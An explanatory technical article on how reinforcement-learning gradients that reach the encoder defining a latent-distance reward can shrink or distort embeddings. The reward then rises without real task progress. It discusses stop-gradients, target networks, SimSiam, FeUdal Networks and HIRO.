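# When reinforcement learning gradients reach the encoder that defines the goal: collapse of latent-distance rewards

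## Rewards measured as distance in a learned space

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A robot that works from a camera has no score, so a common substitute is to give it a picture of the finished job, such as an open drawer or a cup in its target position, and reward it according to how closely its current view resembles the picture.

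Usually a neural network computes the resemblance. In some systems, the training that improves the robot's behaviour can also change this network. The reward can then go up either because the robot moves the cup or because training alters the network until every view matches the goal.

### From pixels to embeddings

Pixel-by-pixel comparison, the obvious way to compare two images, works badly. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) points out that similar configurations of the world can look extremely different as images. A shadow across the table, for example, changes thousands of pixels but is irrelevant to the task. Conversely, a small cup five centimetres from its mark and the same cup fifty centimetres away may differ from the goal image by nearly the same number of pixels, because in both cases the cup has left one patch of the image and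 appeared in another.

So Nair and colleagues, like many after them, first pass each image through an encoder: a network that turns an observation into a vector, called its embedding or latent. They then measure distance between the vectors:

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

Here s is the current observation, g the goal image, e the encoder and e(g) the goal embedding. This latent-distance reward is zero when the two embeddings coincide and negative otherwise. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general form, −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), in which the state and the goal may go through different networks and d may be another measure, such as one based on cosine similarity. The paper presents it alongside the simplest alternative, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that has never reached the goal receives only zeros from that simpler reward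 and learns nothing, whereas a distance-based reward lets it learn that one push was slightly better than the last.

Distance in a learned space can work well as a reward if the space is good. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) is a recent example. Given an instruction such as "open the drawer", a vision-language model compares camera images from the agent's attempts and ranks them by how close they look to the finished task. The top-ranked image becomes the goal, and the agent's reward is minus the Euclidean distance to it in the embedding space of a small encoder. Across seven control and manipulation tasks, the average final success rate was about 95%, compared with about 45% for the best competing method, and was nearly as high as that of an agent trained on the environment's true reward.

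Some designers base the reward on a distance cut-off. In *Wish you were here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) give a reward of 1 when ‖z − z_g‖ < ε and 0 otherwise, where z and z_g are the current and goal embeddings and ε is a tolerance. They use this reward for practice goals assigned to past attempts afterwards. For the real task, which in the hardest case is plugging in an audio jack with two robot arms, the success signal still comes from the environment. In *What Can I Do Here?*, Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021) give a reward of −1 at every step until the robot is within ε of the goal. They argue that an all-or-nothing reward encourages the robot to complete the task.

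Davchev and colleagues set ε from successful demonstrations. They encode the demonstrations, measure how far the embedding moves over a window of five or ten steps, and set ε to the average of those distances plus some multiple of their standard deviation. If the window is too short, the reward misses states that should count as the goal, and if it is too long, the reward includes false positives, which slow learning and can leave the agent with a worse policy. ε is in units of the latent space, so if every embedding shrank by half while ε stayed fixed, many more states would count as the goal.

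### What the actor and the critic learn from

Most of the relevant agents are actor-critics. The actor network, or policy, chooses actions. The critic network predicts the return from those actions, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Both networks can take the embedding z as input instead of the raw image.

The critic learns by comparing its prediction with a target made of one real reward and one further prediction:

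y = r + γ Q̄(z′, a′)

Here z′ is the embedding of the next observation, a′ is the action the actor would take there, and Q̄ is an older copy of the critic. The critic's loss is the squared error (Q(z, a) − y)². The actor's loss is −Q(z, π(z)), where π(z) is the action the actor picks, so it falls when the actor picks actions with a higher predicted value. *iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2024) trains a control agent with these two losses. It refines them by taking the lower of two critics' predictions and by counting several steps of real reward before using the prediction.

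A gradient gives, for each weight in a network, how much and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The software computes the gradient by tracing backwards through the operations that produced the loss. For latent-distance rewards, the main issue is whether that trace passes through the encoder that defines the goal.

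### One push of a cup

Suppose a robot must push a cup to a mark 30 cm along a table, and simplify its encoder to a single weight w that multiplies the cup's position. A real encoder has many weights and takes pixels as input, but the reward is calculated the same way. With w = 0.1, a cup at 10 cm has the embedding 1.0, and the goal embedding is 3.0. The robot pushes the cup to 12 cm, where its embedding is 1.2, so the reward for the push is −1.8.

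Say the critic predicted a return of −20 for this push, and the older copy of the critic predicts −19 from the new position onward. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1.8 + 0.9 × (−19) = −18.9. The prediction was too low by 1.1, so gradient descent raises it.

Training on the critic's loss changes the critic's own weights. But the −20 also depended on the embedding 1.0, and therefore on the encoder weight w. If the actor, the critic and the reward all use this encoder, it is a shared encoder, and the gradient of the critic's loss also changes w unless the designer prevents this.

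A stop-gradient, which programmers also call detaching, leaves the value 1.0 in the loss but makes training treat it as a constant, so this loss cannot move w. Critics also depend on a stop-gradient for their targets. In the loss of Nair and colleagues, the weights behind the target are "treated as a constant", because otherwise gradient descent could close the gap of 1.1 partly by lowering the target toward the bad prediction.

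The older copy Q̄ is a target network, which receives no gradients. To keep the target from jumping whenever the critic changes, the designer updates Q̄ from the trained network, either by copying the weights across at intervals or by blending in a small fraction τ of the new weights at every update, θ̄ ← (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ. Encoders can have such copies as well. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses a slowly averaged encoder to produce targets for a reinforcement learner that predicts its own future embeddings. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026), which models physical systems and involves no reward, freezes the copy for a full pass over the data and then replaces it.

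A stop-gradient holds a value constant within one update, but the program recomputes that value at the next update from weights that have since changed. A target network's weights lag behind the current ones for many updates. This difference can matter in practice. When Scannell and colleagues replaced the slowly updated copy of the encoder in their prediction loss with only a stop-gradient, performance suffered on some tasks, and the agent struggled to learn at all on one of them, swinging up a two-link pendulum.

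The same goes for the reward. Suppose the critic's loss has lowered w from 0.1 to 0.09. The next time the robot pushes the cup from 10 to 12 cm, the reward is −1.62 instead of −1.8, even though the cup moved exactly as before.

### Why share an encoder at all

The cautious choice would therefore be a separate encoder for the reward, trained once and then frozen. Many systems do this, but it takes extra computation. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026), a robot-navigation project with a tight computing budget, describes learning a visual encoder as computationally demanding and uses a frozen, ready-made one instead. A reward based on a large pretrained model still has to run that model on every observation, which Zakharov and Whiteson list among the drawbacks of earlier methods. Sharing one modest encoder among the actor, the critic and the reward takes less computation than using two or three.

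Letting the task's losses train the encoder can also produce better features. An encoder trained only to reproduce its input has to use capacity on everything in that input, relevant or not. In *DeepMDP*, Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) compared such an encoder with one trained to predict rewards and its own next embedding. Their test world was a ring-shaped track seen through 32-by-32-pixel grey images. The prediction-trained encoder recovered the agent's position on the track, while the other gave less meaningful distances, even when it reproduced its input almost perfectly. When the image contained four identical tracks, the prediction-trained encoder learned to ignore which one the agent was on. They then added the same prediction losses to an existing Atari-playing agent, with a single encoder for both jobs, and scores improved on nearly all of 60 games. Scannell and colleagues found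 that adding a reproduction loss to their encoder helped in none of the environments they tried and prevented learning altogether in some.

### When the reward is only a number

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent with a shared encoder and a latent-distance reward does not necessarily train its encoder to increase the reward, because the reward in the critic's target is a fixed number. The usual practice is to compute the reward from the encoder, store the value, and then treat it like a reward from a game, which cannot be differentiated with respect to the agent's weights.

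Zakharov and Whiteson's agent keeps a replay buffer, a store of past steps to learn from. Every 5,000 steps, the program picks the current best goal image, computes the distance from every stored observation to it, and writes the results into the buffer as rewards. The actor-critic algorithm later reads a stored reward, such as −1.8, without access to the subtraction that produced it. A separate update trains the encoder to reconstruct images. In Scannell and colleagues' agent, the actor and critic both read the encoder's output but do not train the encoder. Each of their losses updates only its own network, and the encoder learns from its prediction loss alone. This agent's rewards come from the simulator rather than from latent distance.

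Training can differentiate the reward only if the loss contains the formula −‖e(s) − e(g)‖ itself and gradients can pass through it to the encoder's weights. In the cup example, the formula gives −18w for the push to 12 cm, and the quickest way to raise that value is to lower w. Thresholded rewards are an exception. They are flat on both sides of a cut-off, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has no slope to follow, even though a collapsed encoder would still produce the full reward.

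None of this makes a shared encoder safe. In the example, the critic's loss moved w, which changed the reward, and the actor's loss could move w too. When gradients flow through the reward formula, the loss directly favours smaller distances, but when the reward is a plain number, one has to show that some other loss happens to reduce them.

### Two neighbouring faults

An encoder can give bad rewards even if reinforcement learning has not degraded it. Nair and colleagues found that distances in an ordinary autoencoder's embedding often led to no meaningful behaviour. Rewards based on CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to captions, tend to be noisy, which Zakharov and Whiteson attribute to the mismatch between CLIP's training images and robot simulators. Davchev and colleagues measured the problem more directly by testing how accurately a simple classifier could predict from an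 embedding how far along a task the robot was. With an encoder trained to reproduce its input, accuracy was 88.6% on familiar recordings and 63.6% on new ones. With an encoder trained to line up matching moments across different demonstrations, it was 86.2% and 79.2%, and the agents that used this encoder also performed better. When an encoder is poor from the start, the remedy is a better encoder. If training is degrading the encoder instead, latent reward should improve while true success stalls or falls.

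The collapse of a latent-distance reward can also be confused with encoder collapse that has nothing to do with reward. An encoder has collapsed when it gives different states the same or nearly the same embedding. Scannell and colleagues distinguish complete collapse, in which every observation gets the same constant vector, from dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings span only part of the available space. Even dimensional collapse could make a latent-distance reward fail if the missing part encoded the cup's position.

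Gelada and colleagues saw complete collapse on their ring track. One of their losses measured how well the model predicted the next embedding. The encoder produces that embedding, so if it outputs zero for every image, the prediction is perfect and the loss is zero. They report that gradient descent tends to find this solution early in training. The pattern persists in newer models. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), removing the term that keeps embeddings spread out reduced prediction error almost to zero, while task success fell. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) finds, in a model simple enough to solve on paper, that a stop-gradient makes solutions without collapse possible.

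The ring-track encoder escaped collapse because it was also trained to predict the reward, and all-zero embeddings carry no information about that. After a few thousand updates, it predicted the next embedding slightly less accurately but the reward much more accurately, and useful embeddings appeared. Gelada and colleagues warn that this escape is often much harder in Atari games. On the ring track, however, the reward came from the environment, which rewarded running clockwise whatever the encoder did. Predicting a latent-distance reward doesn't provide the same escape, because once all embeddings are equal, the reward is zero in every state and can be predicted without telling states apart.

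## How gradients can shrink the distance to the goal

Training can change the encoder behind a latent-distance reward in four ways, and only the reward path pushes directly for smaller distances.

- Reward path: the training program differentiates the reward itself, so the gradient runs through −‖e(s) − e(g)‖ into the encoder's weights.
- Actor path: the gradient of the actor's loss, −Q(z, π(z)), reaches the encoder through the actor's input or through the critic's. The loss then falls if the encoder makes the present view look like something the critic rates highly. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, close the route through the critic's input by giving the critic a frozen copy of the encoder in this loss.
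- Critic path: the gradient of the critic's prediction loss reaches the encoder, while the reward counts as a fixed number.
- Data path: the agent decides where to go, and so decides which images the encoder later learns from.

Most of the evidence on the actor path comes from agents that learn from pixels, and most of the evidence on the data path comes from robots that train an encoder on images they collect themselves. For the reward and critic paths, an encoder with one or two weights is enough to derive the effects by hand. The calculations below are derivations, not measurements of a trained agent. The closest published analyses mostly cover encoders that learn without reward.

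### Differentiating the reward

Take an encoder that is a single matrix, e(s) = Ws, and a reward of −‖W(s − g)‖². (Squaring the distance keeps the algebra short.) The gradient of this reward with respect to W is −2W(s − g)(s − g)ᵀ. Averaged over the training data, it becomes −2WΣ, where Σ is the mean of (s − g)(s − g)ᵀ, a matrix that records how far states lie from their goals and in which directions. One step of gradient ascent with learning rate η therefore gives

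W ← W(I − 2ηΣ)

No action appears in this formula. The data can be a fixed set of old recordings and the reward will still rise.

Suppose W starts as the identity matrix I, so that each embedding equals the true state. Let η = 0.05, and let Σ have eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, which are the mean squared gaps between state and goal along two axes of the world. Each step multiplies latent lengths by 1 − 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.9 on the first axis and by 0.975 on the second. For a true separation of 1, the latent distance falls below 0.1 after 22 steps on the first axis and after 91 on the second. Over the first 22 steps, the average reward rises from −1.25 to about −0.09, even though the true states and goals have not moved.

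The two axes shrink at different speeds, so the reward can rank states incorrectly. After 22 steps, an object 1 unit from its goal along the first axis has a measured distance of 0.10, while an object only 0.25 units away along the second has a measured distance of 0.14. The reward now ranks the larger error as the better state. The axis that vanishes first is also the one on which states lie furthest from their goals, so it is probably where the agent has most left to do. Well before complete collapse, the agent is learning the wrong task even though its reward looks excellent. Shrinking every distance by the same factor would do less damage. Halving all the distances, for example, would halve all the returns and leave the best action unchanged, at least until the reward was combined with something in fixed units, such as the tolerance ε or a penalty for using energy.

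The unsquared distance is worse in one respect, because in one dimension its gradient doesn't weaken as the encoder weight w shrinks. With an average gap of 1 and the same learning rate, w loses 0.05 at every step and reaches zero at step 20, whereas with the squared distance w only approaches zero.

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) derives the same equation from a different problem. It studies image encoders that learn to give matching embeddings to two altered copies, or views, of one picture, such as two different crops. A small extra network, the predictor, uses one view's embedding to guess the other's. The paper proves that if gradients flow into both sides of the comparison, the weights of a linear encoder go to zero, provided the pull toward zero acts in every direction and never fades out. Without the predictor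 and weight decay, the rate of shrinkage depends only on how much the two views differ, which is Σ with a second view in place of the goal.

A deep network trained with other losses may collapse only partially. Suppose a further loss, k‖W − I‖², holds the encoder near its starting point. On an axis with eigenvalue λ, the two gradients then balance at a scale of k/(k + λ). With k = 1, that is 0.5 on the first axis and 0.8 on the second. Training converges, the reward stops rising and every state still has a distinct embedding, but the distances are wrong by different amounts in different directions. A designer who checks only for complete collapse could miss this distortion.

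### Predicting a reward that the encoder helps to produce

On the critic path, training can't differentiate the reward, but a collapsed encoder can still minimize the critic's loss. Suppose the encoder has collapsed completely, so that every reward is 0, and the critic predicts 0 for every action. The target is then y = 0 + γ × 0 = 0, so the squared error on every stored step is 0, its lowest possible value. The gradient of that error is 2(Q − y) multiplied by the derivative of Q, which is zero for every weight in the critic and the encoder, so training on this loss can never leave this state.

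The thresholded reward has the same problem. A collapsed encoder gives a reward of 1 at every step, and with γ = 0.9, a critic that predicts 10 everywhere is exactly right, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

Critic training does not necessarily lead to a constant encoder, even though a constant encoder can give zero loss. Training would stop at that point, but whether it gets there depends on the gradients along the way. As long as the embeddings still differ, the reward for a near cup differs from the reward for a far one, and the critic can predict that difference only if its input contains it. The critic loss therefore also pushes a working encoder to keep its distances.

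A two-weight example makes the competition visible. Put the goal at position 0 and the cup at distance x. The embedding is wx and the reward is −wx. The critic multiplies the embedding by a weight of its own, so Q = −vwx, which is correct when v = 1. Count only the immediate reward (γ = 0), and treat it as a fixed number at each update. Gradient descent on the squared error then changes w in proportion to vw(1 − v), and v in proportion to w²(1 − v). If v lies between 0 and 1, meaning that the critic understates how much distance matters, w grows. If v is above 1, w shrinks. With small, equal learning rates the quantity w² − v² stays constant, which fixes the end point. Starting from w = 1:

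| Critic weight v at the start | v at the end | Encoder weight w at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 0 |

New critics commonly start with small outputs, and in this example such a critic stretches the encoder. The encoder collapses only if the critic initially overestimates distance by more than about 41%. (The conserved quantity is not specific to rewards. Tian and colleagues prove that its matrix version is conserved for their encoder and predictor when there is no weight decay.) Real critics predict rewards many steps ahead and have thousands of weights, so we can't use this example to estimate how likely they are to cause collapse. It does show that the critic path can shrink distances but doesn't always do so.

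How well reward prediction protects against collapse depends on where the reward comes from. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) contrasts value learning with self-prediction, which trains an encoder to predict its own next embedding. Both learn from targets that they partly generate, but value learning also uses the immediate reward, which normally comes from outside the learned model. A latent-distance reward is less independent because it also depends on the encoder.

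Gelada and colleagues proved a guarantee that illustrates the weakness. Under smoothness conditions, the difference in value between two states is at most a constant times the distance between their embeddings, plus a term that vanishes when the model predicts both rewards and next embeddings perfectly. With perfect prediction, then, two states with different values can't share an embedding. This rules out a constant encoder in any task where values differ, provided the environment sets the rewards. But if the encoder sets them, a constant encoder gives every state the same value, and both sides of the bound are zero. The bound still holds, so it doesn't rule out collapse.

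Even outside rewards do not reliably prevent collapse. Scannell and colleagues keep their embeddings spread out by quantisation, rounding each coordinate to one of a few levels. When they replaced the rounding with a network that predicted the reward, the embeddings still underwent dimensional collapse and the agent performed poorly. Ni and colleagues tracked rank, the number of independent directions that a batch of embeddings spans, on 20 small grid-world tasks whose reward is zero until the agent finishes. The embeddings of an agent trained on its value loss alone lost rank over time. A nearly constant reward provides little training signal for telling states apart, and a latent-distance reward approaches a constant as it shrinks.

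### Detaching the goal but not the state

Detaching the goal embedding in the reward path stops the gradient from moving it toward the state embedding. The gradient can still move the state embedding toward the goal embedding, and the same weights produce both.

With a single fixed goal, the failure is immediate because the goal embedding is a constant vector, and an encoder that outputs this vector for every image gets the full reward. The failure takes longer with many different goals because no constant vector matches them all at first.

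Suppose the state s and the goal g are positions on a line, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A high ρ means that the agent is usually near its goal. If the goal copy's weight w̄ is held fixed, the w that minimises the average of (ws − w̄g)² is ρw̄. This is smaller than w̄ because the state predicts the goal imperfectly, so the best prediction is closer to the mean. Each refresh of the goal copy sets w̄ to the new w, so repeated training and refreshing multiplies the scale by ρ each time. At ρ = 0.9, the scale falls to 0.35 of its initial value after ten refreshes and 0.12 after twenty. The scale shrinks faster when the agent is worse at reaching its goals, falling to 0.06 after four refreshes at ρ = 0.5.

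The formula of Tian and colleagues gives the same factor if one removes the predictor and the weight decay and holds the target copy still. In their notation the factor is X/(X + X′), where X is the variance that two views share and X′ the variance added by cropping or recolouring, and in one dimension that ratio is the correlation between the views. (The refresh-by-refresh reading is a derivation from their equation; they go straight to the case with no lag and prove that the weights decay to zero.)

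A bare stop-gradient amounts to refreshing the goal copy at every step. With ρ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.05, the squared-distance reward gives:

| Embeddings that the gradient can reach | Scale after one step | Steps until a distance of 1 reads below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| State and goal | 0.98 | 114 |
| State only | 0.99 | 230 |
| Neither | 1 | never, by this path |

Detaching the goal has halved the speed of the collapse and done nothing else.

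Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found the same factor of one half and observed collapse during training. Their system, SimSiam, trains an image encoder to match two views of each picture by cosine similarity, with a predictor on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. They measured accuracy by fitting a simple classifier to the frozen embeddings of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 67.7% with both the predictor and the stop-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the training loss quickly reached its minimum possible value, the spread of the outputs fell to zero and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance. With the stop-gradient but no predictor, they also observed collapse, and accuracy was again 0.1%. They explain that their loss compares the views in both directions, so without the predictor, the gradients of its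 two stop-gradient terms add up to half the gradient they would get with no stop-gradient. A version that compares the views in only one direction also failed without the predictor.

(Chance-level accuracy alone wouldn't prove collapse, as Chen and He point out. When they froze the predictor at random weights, accuracy was 1.5%, but there the loss stayed high and training simply didn't converge.)

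A one-sided stop-gradient works in some systems, but it is easy to copy it without the predictor that makes it work. In the line example, a predictor would multiply the state embedding by p before the comparison. If it learns faster than the encoder, p settles at its best value, ρ, where the predictor fully corrects for the imperfect clue and the gradient on w is zero. Without a predictor, w has to make that correction, and makes it again after every refresh. If gradients flow into both sides, a predictor doesn't help, because even at the best value of p the remaining error is proportional to w²(1 − ρ²), so a smaller w always lowers it.

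Tang and colleagues prove a general version for self-prediction with a linear encoder. If the predictor is always optimal, the target is detached and the steps are infinitesimally small, the matrix of inner products between the encoder's columns never changes, so columns that start out different can't merge. They also tested two-column encoders, whose columns started at right angles, in 100 small, randomly generated environments. The columns began to line up when gradients could enter the target or when noise corrupted the predictor. With steps of ordinary size, some collapse occurred even in the recommended set-up.

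Ni and colleagues extend the theorem to encoders that read a history of observations and to slowly averaged target copies, then test it on simulated walking robots. When gradients could enter the target, embeddings that began with the full rank of 50 fell to low rank, and returns fell too. Detached targets did much better. On the grid-world tasks, embeddings kept their rank with slowly averaged targets but lost some of it with plain stop-gradients, a difference that the theorem doesn't predict. The position of the predictor also matters. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports that SimSiam collapses if both views pass through the predictor.

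A latent-distance reward has no predictor, and adding one would stop it from measuring distance correctly. With a predictor of p = 0.9, the reward would compare 0.9 times an embedding with the embedding itself, so a cup exactly on its mark would no longer score zero. The published proofs that stop-gradients prevent collapse therefore don't apply to a reward that detaches only the goal.

Detaching both sides turns the reward back into a plain number, which closes the reward path completely but leaves the other three open. It also causes a problem in agents that improve their actions by differentiating the reward through a learned model of the world, because detaching the state embedding cuts off the gradient that trains the actor. The designer of such an agent can instead freeze the reward encoder's weights, so that the gradient passes through the encoder to the action without changing the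 encoder.

### Scale, direction and distance from the past

Everything above used Euclidean distance, which shrinks when the embeddings shrink. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so halving every embedding leaves it unchanged. Its gradient therefore has no component that changes the overall scale, and it cannot steadily shrink the embeddings toward zero.

The encoder can, however, shrink the angles between embeddings. Suppose the state is (1, 1), the goal is (1, 0), and the encoder keeps the first coordinate but multiplies the second by b. The cosine similarity of their embeddings is then 1/√(1 + b²), which rises from 0.71 at b = 1 to 0.995 at b = 0.1. The encoder has nearly aligned the state with the goal by shrinking the only coordinate in which they differ. Taken to the limit, shrinking angles makes all embeddings point in the same direction, whatever their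 lengths.

Chen and He recorded this collapse. They rescaled each output to length 1 before measuring spread, so the zero spread they found means that the outputs all pointed in the same direction. Their collapsed and healthy runs used the same rescaling and the same batch normalisation (a standard step that re-centres and rescales activations inside a network), so neither was enough to prevent collapse. The same applies to a latent-distance reward that takes the Euclidean distance between embeddings scaled to unit length. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so this reward is effectively the cosine reward.

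Some rewards encourage the agent to move away from where it has been, for example +‖W(s − p)‖², where p is an earlier state. This flips the sign of the reward-path update, so each step changes W to W(I + 2ηΣ), with Σ now built from the differences s − p. With η = 0.05 and an eigenvalue of 1, latent lengths grow by 10% a step and are about eight times as large after 22 steps. A constant encoder gives the lowest possible reward, so the reward path leads away from collapse. However, the agent's reward can still rise without any change in its behavior, because a small arm movement that had a latent length of 1 now has a latent length of 8. The critic path can also still lead to collapse, because a constant encoder with zero reward and zero predicted value has zero loss.

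A reward can also combine closeness to the goal with distance from past states. On the reward path, these two terms push the scale of each latent axis in opposite directions. The encoder shrinks an axis if the mean squared distance along it is larger from states to their goals than from states to their own past, and stretches the axis if the reverse holds. Early in training, when the agent barely moves and the goals are far away, most axes would shrink.

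## FeUdal Networks: a gradient blocked to avoid trivial solutions

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero et al., 2017) describes a game-playing agent, FuN, that earns reward for moving through a latent space it is still learning. Its upper level, the Manager, outputs a direction in latent space as the goal. Its lower level, the Worker, picks the game actions and earns a bonus when the latent state moves in that direction. The bonus matters in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points come only after a long run of correct moves.

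The Manager's own network produces the goal vector, and the agent receives no goal image. Training could therefore make the goal and the movement match by changing either the goal or the encoder used to measure the movement.

### The same cosine in two formulas

Each screen image passes through a perceptual module, a convolutional network that both levels share. The Manager adds one more layer to get the latent state s, so the reward encoder is the shared module plus this extra layer. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, then turns s into the goal g, a unit vector.

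The Worker's bonus looks back over the last c goals, with c = 10 in the experiments:

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c

Each term compares an earlier goal with the latent movement since the Manager set that goal. The term is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The Worker maximises the game score plus α times this bonus, where α is a weight between 0 and 1.

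The Manager learns from the game score alone, by this update:

∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ))

Here θ is the network's weights, and A_t, the advantage, is the return the agent received minus the return the Manager's critic predicted. The update turns the goal toward the direction in which the latent state moved if the next ten steps went better than predicted, and away from it if they went worse. Vezhnevets and colleagues show that this is a proper policy gradient if the Worker's movements follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around the goal direction, which the bonus encourages.

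The cosine in the Manager's update is also the i = c term of the Worker's bonus at step t + c. If the gradient could pass through s, training the Manager would change the encoder in ways that directly alter the Worker's reward. This is the reward path, and it runs through the Manager's loss. The Worker's own loss doesn't create this path, because there the bonus is only a number that multiplies the gradient of the action probabilities.

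FeUdal Networks blocks the gradient through s in the Manager's update. According to a note under the update, ignoring the dependence of s on θ "avoids trivial solutions". The paper doesn't describe these solutions or report a run that found one, so the block counts as a precaution.

### Turning the movement instead of the goal

A small example shows what blocking the gradient could prevent. Suppose the latent space starts as a map of the screen, so that a move to the right has the latent direction (1, 0) and a move up has (0, 1). The Manager's goal is (1, 0), but the Worker moves up, so the cosine between the goal and the move is 0. The score is better than predicted, with an advantage of 1. Suppose also that the update is repeated on this one episode with a learning rate of 0.1, and that it changes only angles.

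With the gradient blocked, updates can change only the goal's direction. After 20 updates, the goal points within 14° of (0, 1) and the cosine is 0.97. The Manager has learned to set upward goals because moving up led to reward.

If the goal stays fixed and the gradient updates the encoder instead, the latent direction of an upward move rotates to within 14° of (1, 0) after 20 updates, and the cosine is again 0.97. The Worker would now receive nearly the full bonus for going up when the goal was to go right.

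If the gradient weren't blocked, the goal and the encoding of the upward move would turn toward each other and meet halfway, at 45°. The upward move would then match the goal perfectly, but a move to the right, still encoded as (1, 0), would earn 0.71 for the same goal. Each time this happens with another pair of directions, the encodings of different moves become harder to tell apart.

Unlike the gradient from a plain distance reward, this one can reverse. A negative advantage pushes the encoded movement away from the goal, and once the critic predicts well, positive and negative advantages roughly balance. Without the gradient block, the encoder that best fits the update would then have a single axis, with moves that tend to beat the critic's predictions pointing one way and moves that tend to fall short pointing the other. The Manager could output the same goal forever. The problem could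 be worse early in training, when a new critic typically predicts returns near zero. In a game with positive scores, almost every advantage is then positive, so the update favors an encoder that aligns every movement with the goal. An encoder that tracked only a running clock on the screen would do this, since the clock moves the same way whatever the Worker does.

A constant encoder, the usual result of training with distance rewards, does not earn a high cosine reward. If the latent state never moves, the cosine is 0/0, which software commonly evaluates as 0, well below the maximum of 1. An encoder of position can't make all latent movements point in the same direction, because walking somewhere and back produces two opposite movements.

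### Why the Worker's gradients stop at the goal

FuN also blocks the gradient from the Worker's actions to the goals, for a different reason. The Worker adds up the last ten goals, applies a linear map to the sum and uses the result to set its action probabilities. Every step is differentiable, so this gradient could have trained the goals directly. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the goals would then lose their meaning and become ordinary internal variables.

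Suppose the Worker happened to go left whenever it received (0, 1). A gradient from the game score would not correct this, since any code works as long as both levels use it consistently. The Manager's separate update does, because it compares each goal with the latent movement that followed. The linear map also has no constant term, so the Worker cannot replace the goals with a fixed vector of its own.

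### What still trains the shared module

In FuN, no gradients pass from Worker to Manager through the goals, but the Worker's losses train the perceptual module that both levels use. The Worker's learning can therefore still change the space used to compute its bonus, although the paper describes FuN as passing no gradients between the two levels.

| Loss | Trains the shared module | Trains the Manager's extra layer | Reward it depends on |
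|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's goal update | Yes | Yes | Game score |
| Manager's critic | Yes | Yes | Game score |
| Worker's policy loss | Yes | No | Game score and bonus |
| Worker's critic | Yes | No | Game score and bonus |

The table assumes that each critic reads the recurrent state of its own level, which the paper implies but does not state. The table includes the goal update because the recurrent network computes g from s. The guard blocks the gradient into s where s is used to measure movement, but the gradient still flows back through g into the s used as the network's input.

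Gradients can therefore still reach the shared module through both the actor and the critic. If the module stopped distinguishing two places, the Manager's extra layer couldn't restore the difference. The game score doesn't depend on the encoder, so learning from it should help the module keep such distinctions. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the score is zero until the agent reaches the first key, and until then the Worker's critic predicts only the bonus.

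### No run without the guard

Vezhnevets and colleagues removed or replaced several parts of FuN, but never the guard. They report these comparisons almost entirely as learning curves.

- In one variant, gradients from the Worker trained the goals and there was no bonus. In others, the Manager learned its goals by a standard policy gradient, or set absolute positions instead of directions. All three learned something but did significantly worse than the full agent.
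- A Worker trained on the bonus alone did better than those three, and still worse than the full agent.
- Cutting the Manager's horizon from 10 steps to 1 hurt less than most other changes. Replacing its slow-ticking recurrent network with a standard one made the agent fail outright.
- Varying α between 0 and 1 gave mixed results after 200 million observations. Higher values went with higher scores on Gravitar and Amidar, while on other games the best value could be below 1.

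The first variant comes closest to the question, but it changed two things at once. It let the Worker's gradients flow into the goals and also removed the latent reward, so there was no latent reward for those gradients to corrupt.

There is some evidence that the encoder stayed useful with the gradient blocked. On Montezuma's Revenge, FuN solved the first room within 200 million observations, while a recurrent agent without the hierarchy needed more than 300 million. For each moment in the first room, Vezhnevets and colleagues also found the later state that best matched the goal. The matches clustered at a few sensible waypoints, including the ladder and the key, which a collapsed latent space would be unlikely to produce. However, the researchers ran each method 100 times with random settings and plotted the average of the best five runs. If the encoder degraded in some of the other 95,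 the curves wouldn't show it.

### HIRO takes the encoder out of the reward

The next year, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept the two levels and dropped the learned space. Their agent, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant"). The upper level asks for a change g in the robot's measured position and joint angles, and the lower level earns

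r = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

where s is now the raw measurement. No trained weight appears in this reward, so no gradient can corrupt it.

They also rebuilt three of FuN's design choices inside HIRO, one at a time and then together. The table gives the best policy's result within 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs. The first task is scored as apples collected minus bombs touched, and the others are scored by success rate.

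| Version | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO, raw measurements | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With a learned embedding | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a cosine reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With a FuN-style Manager update | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With all three | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

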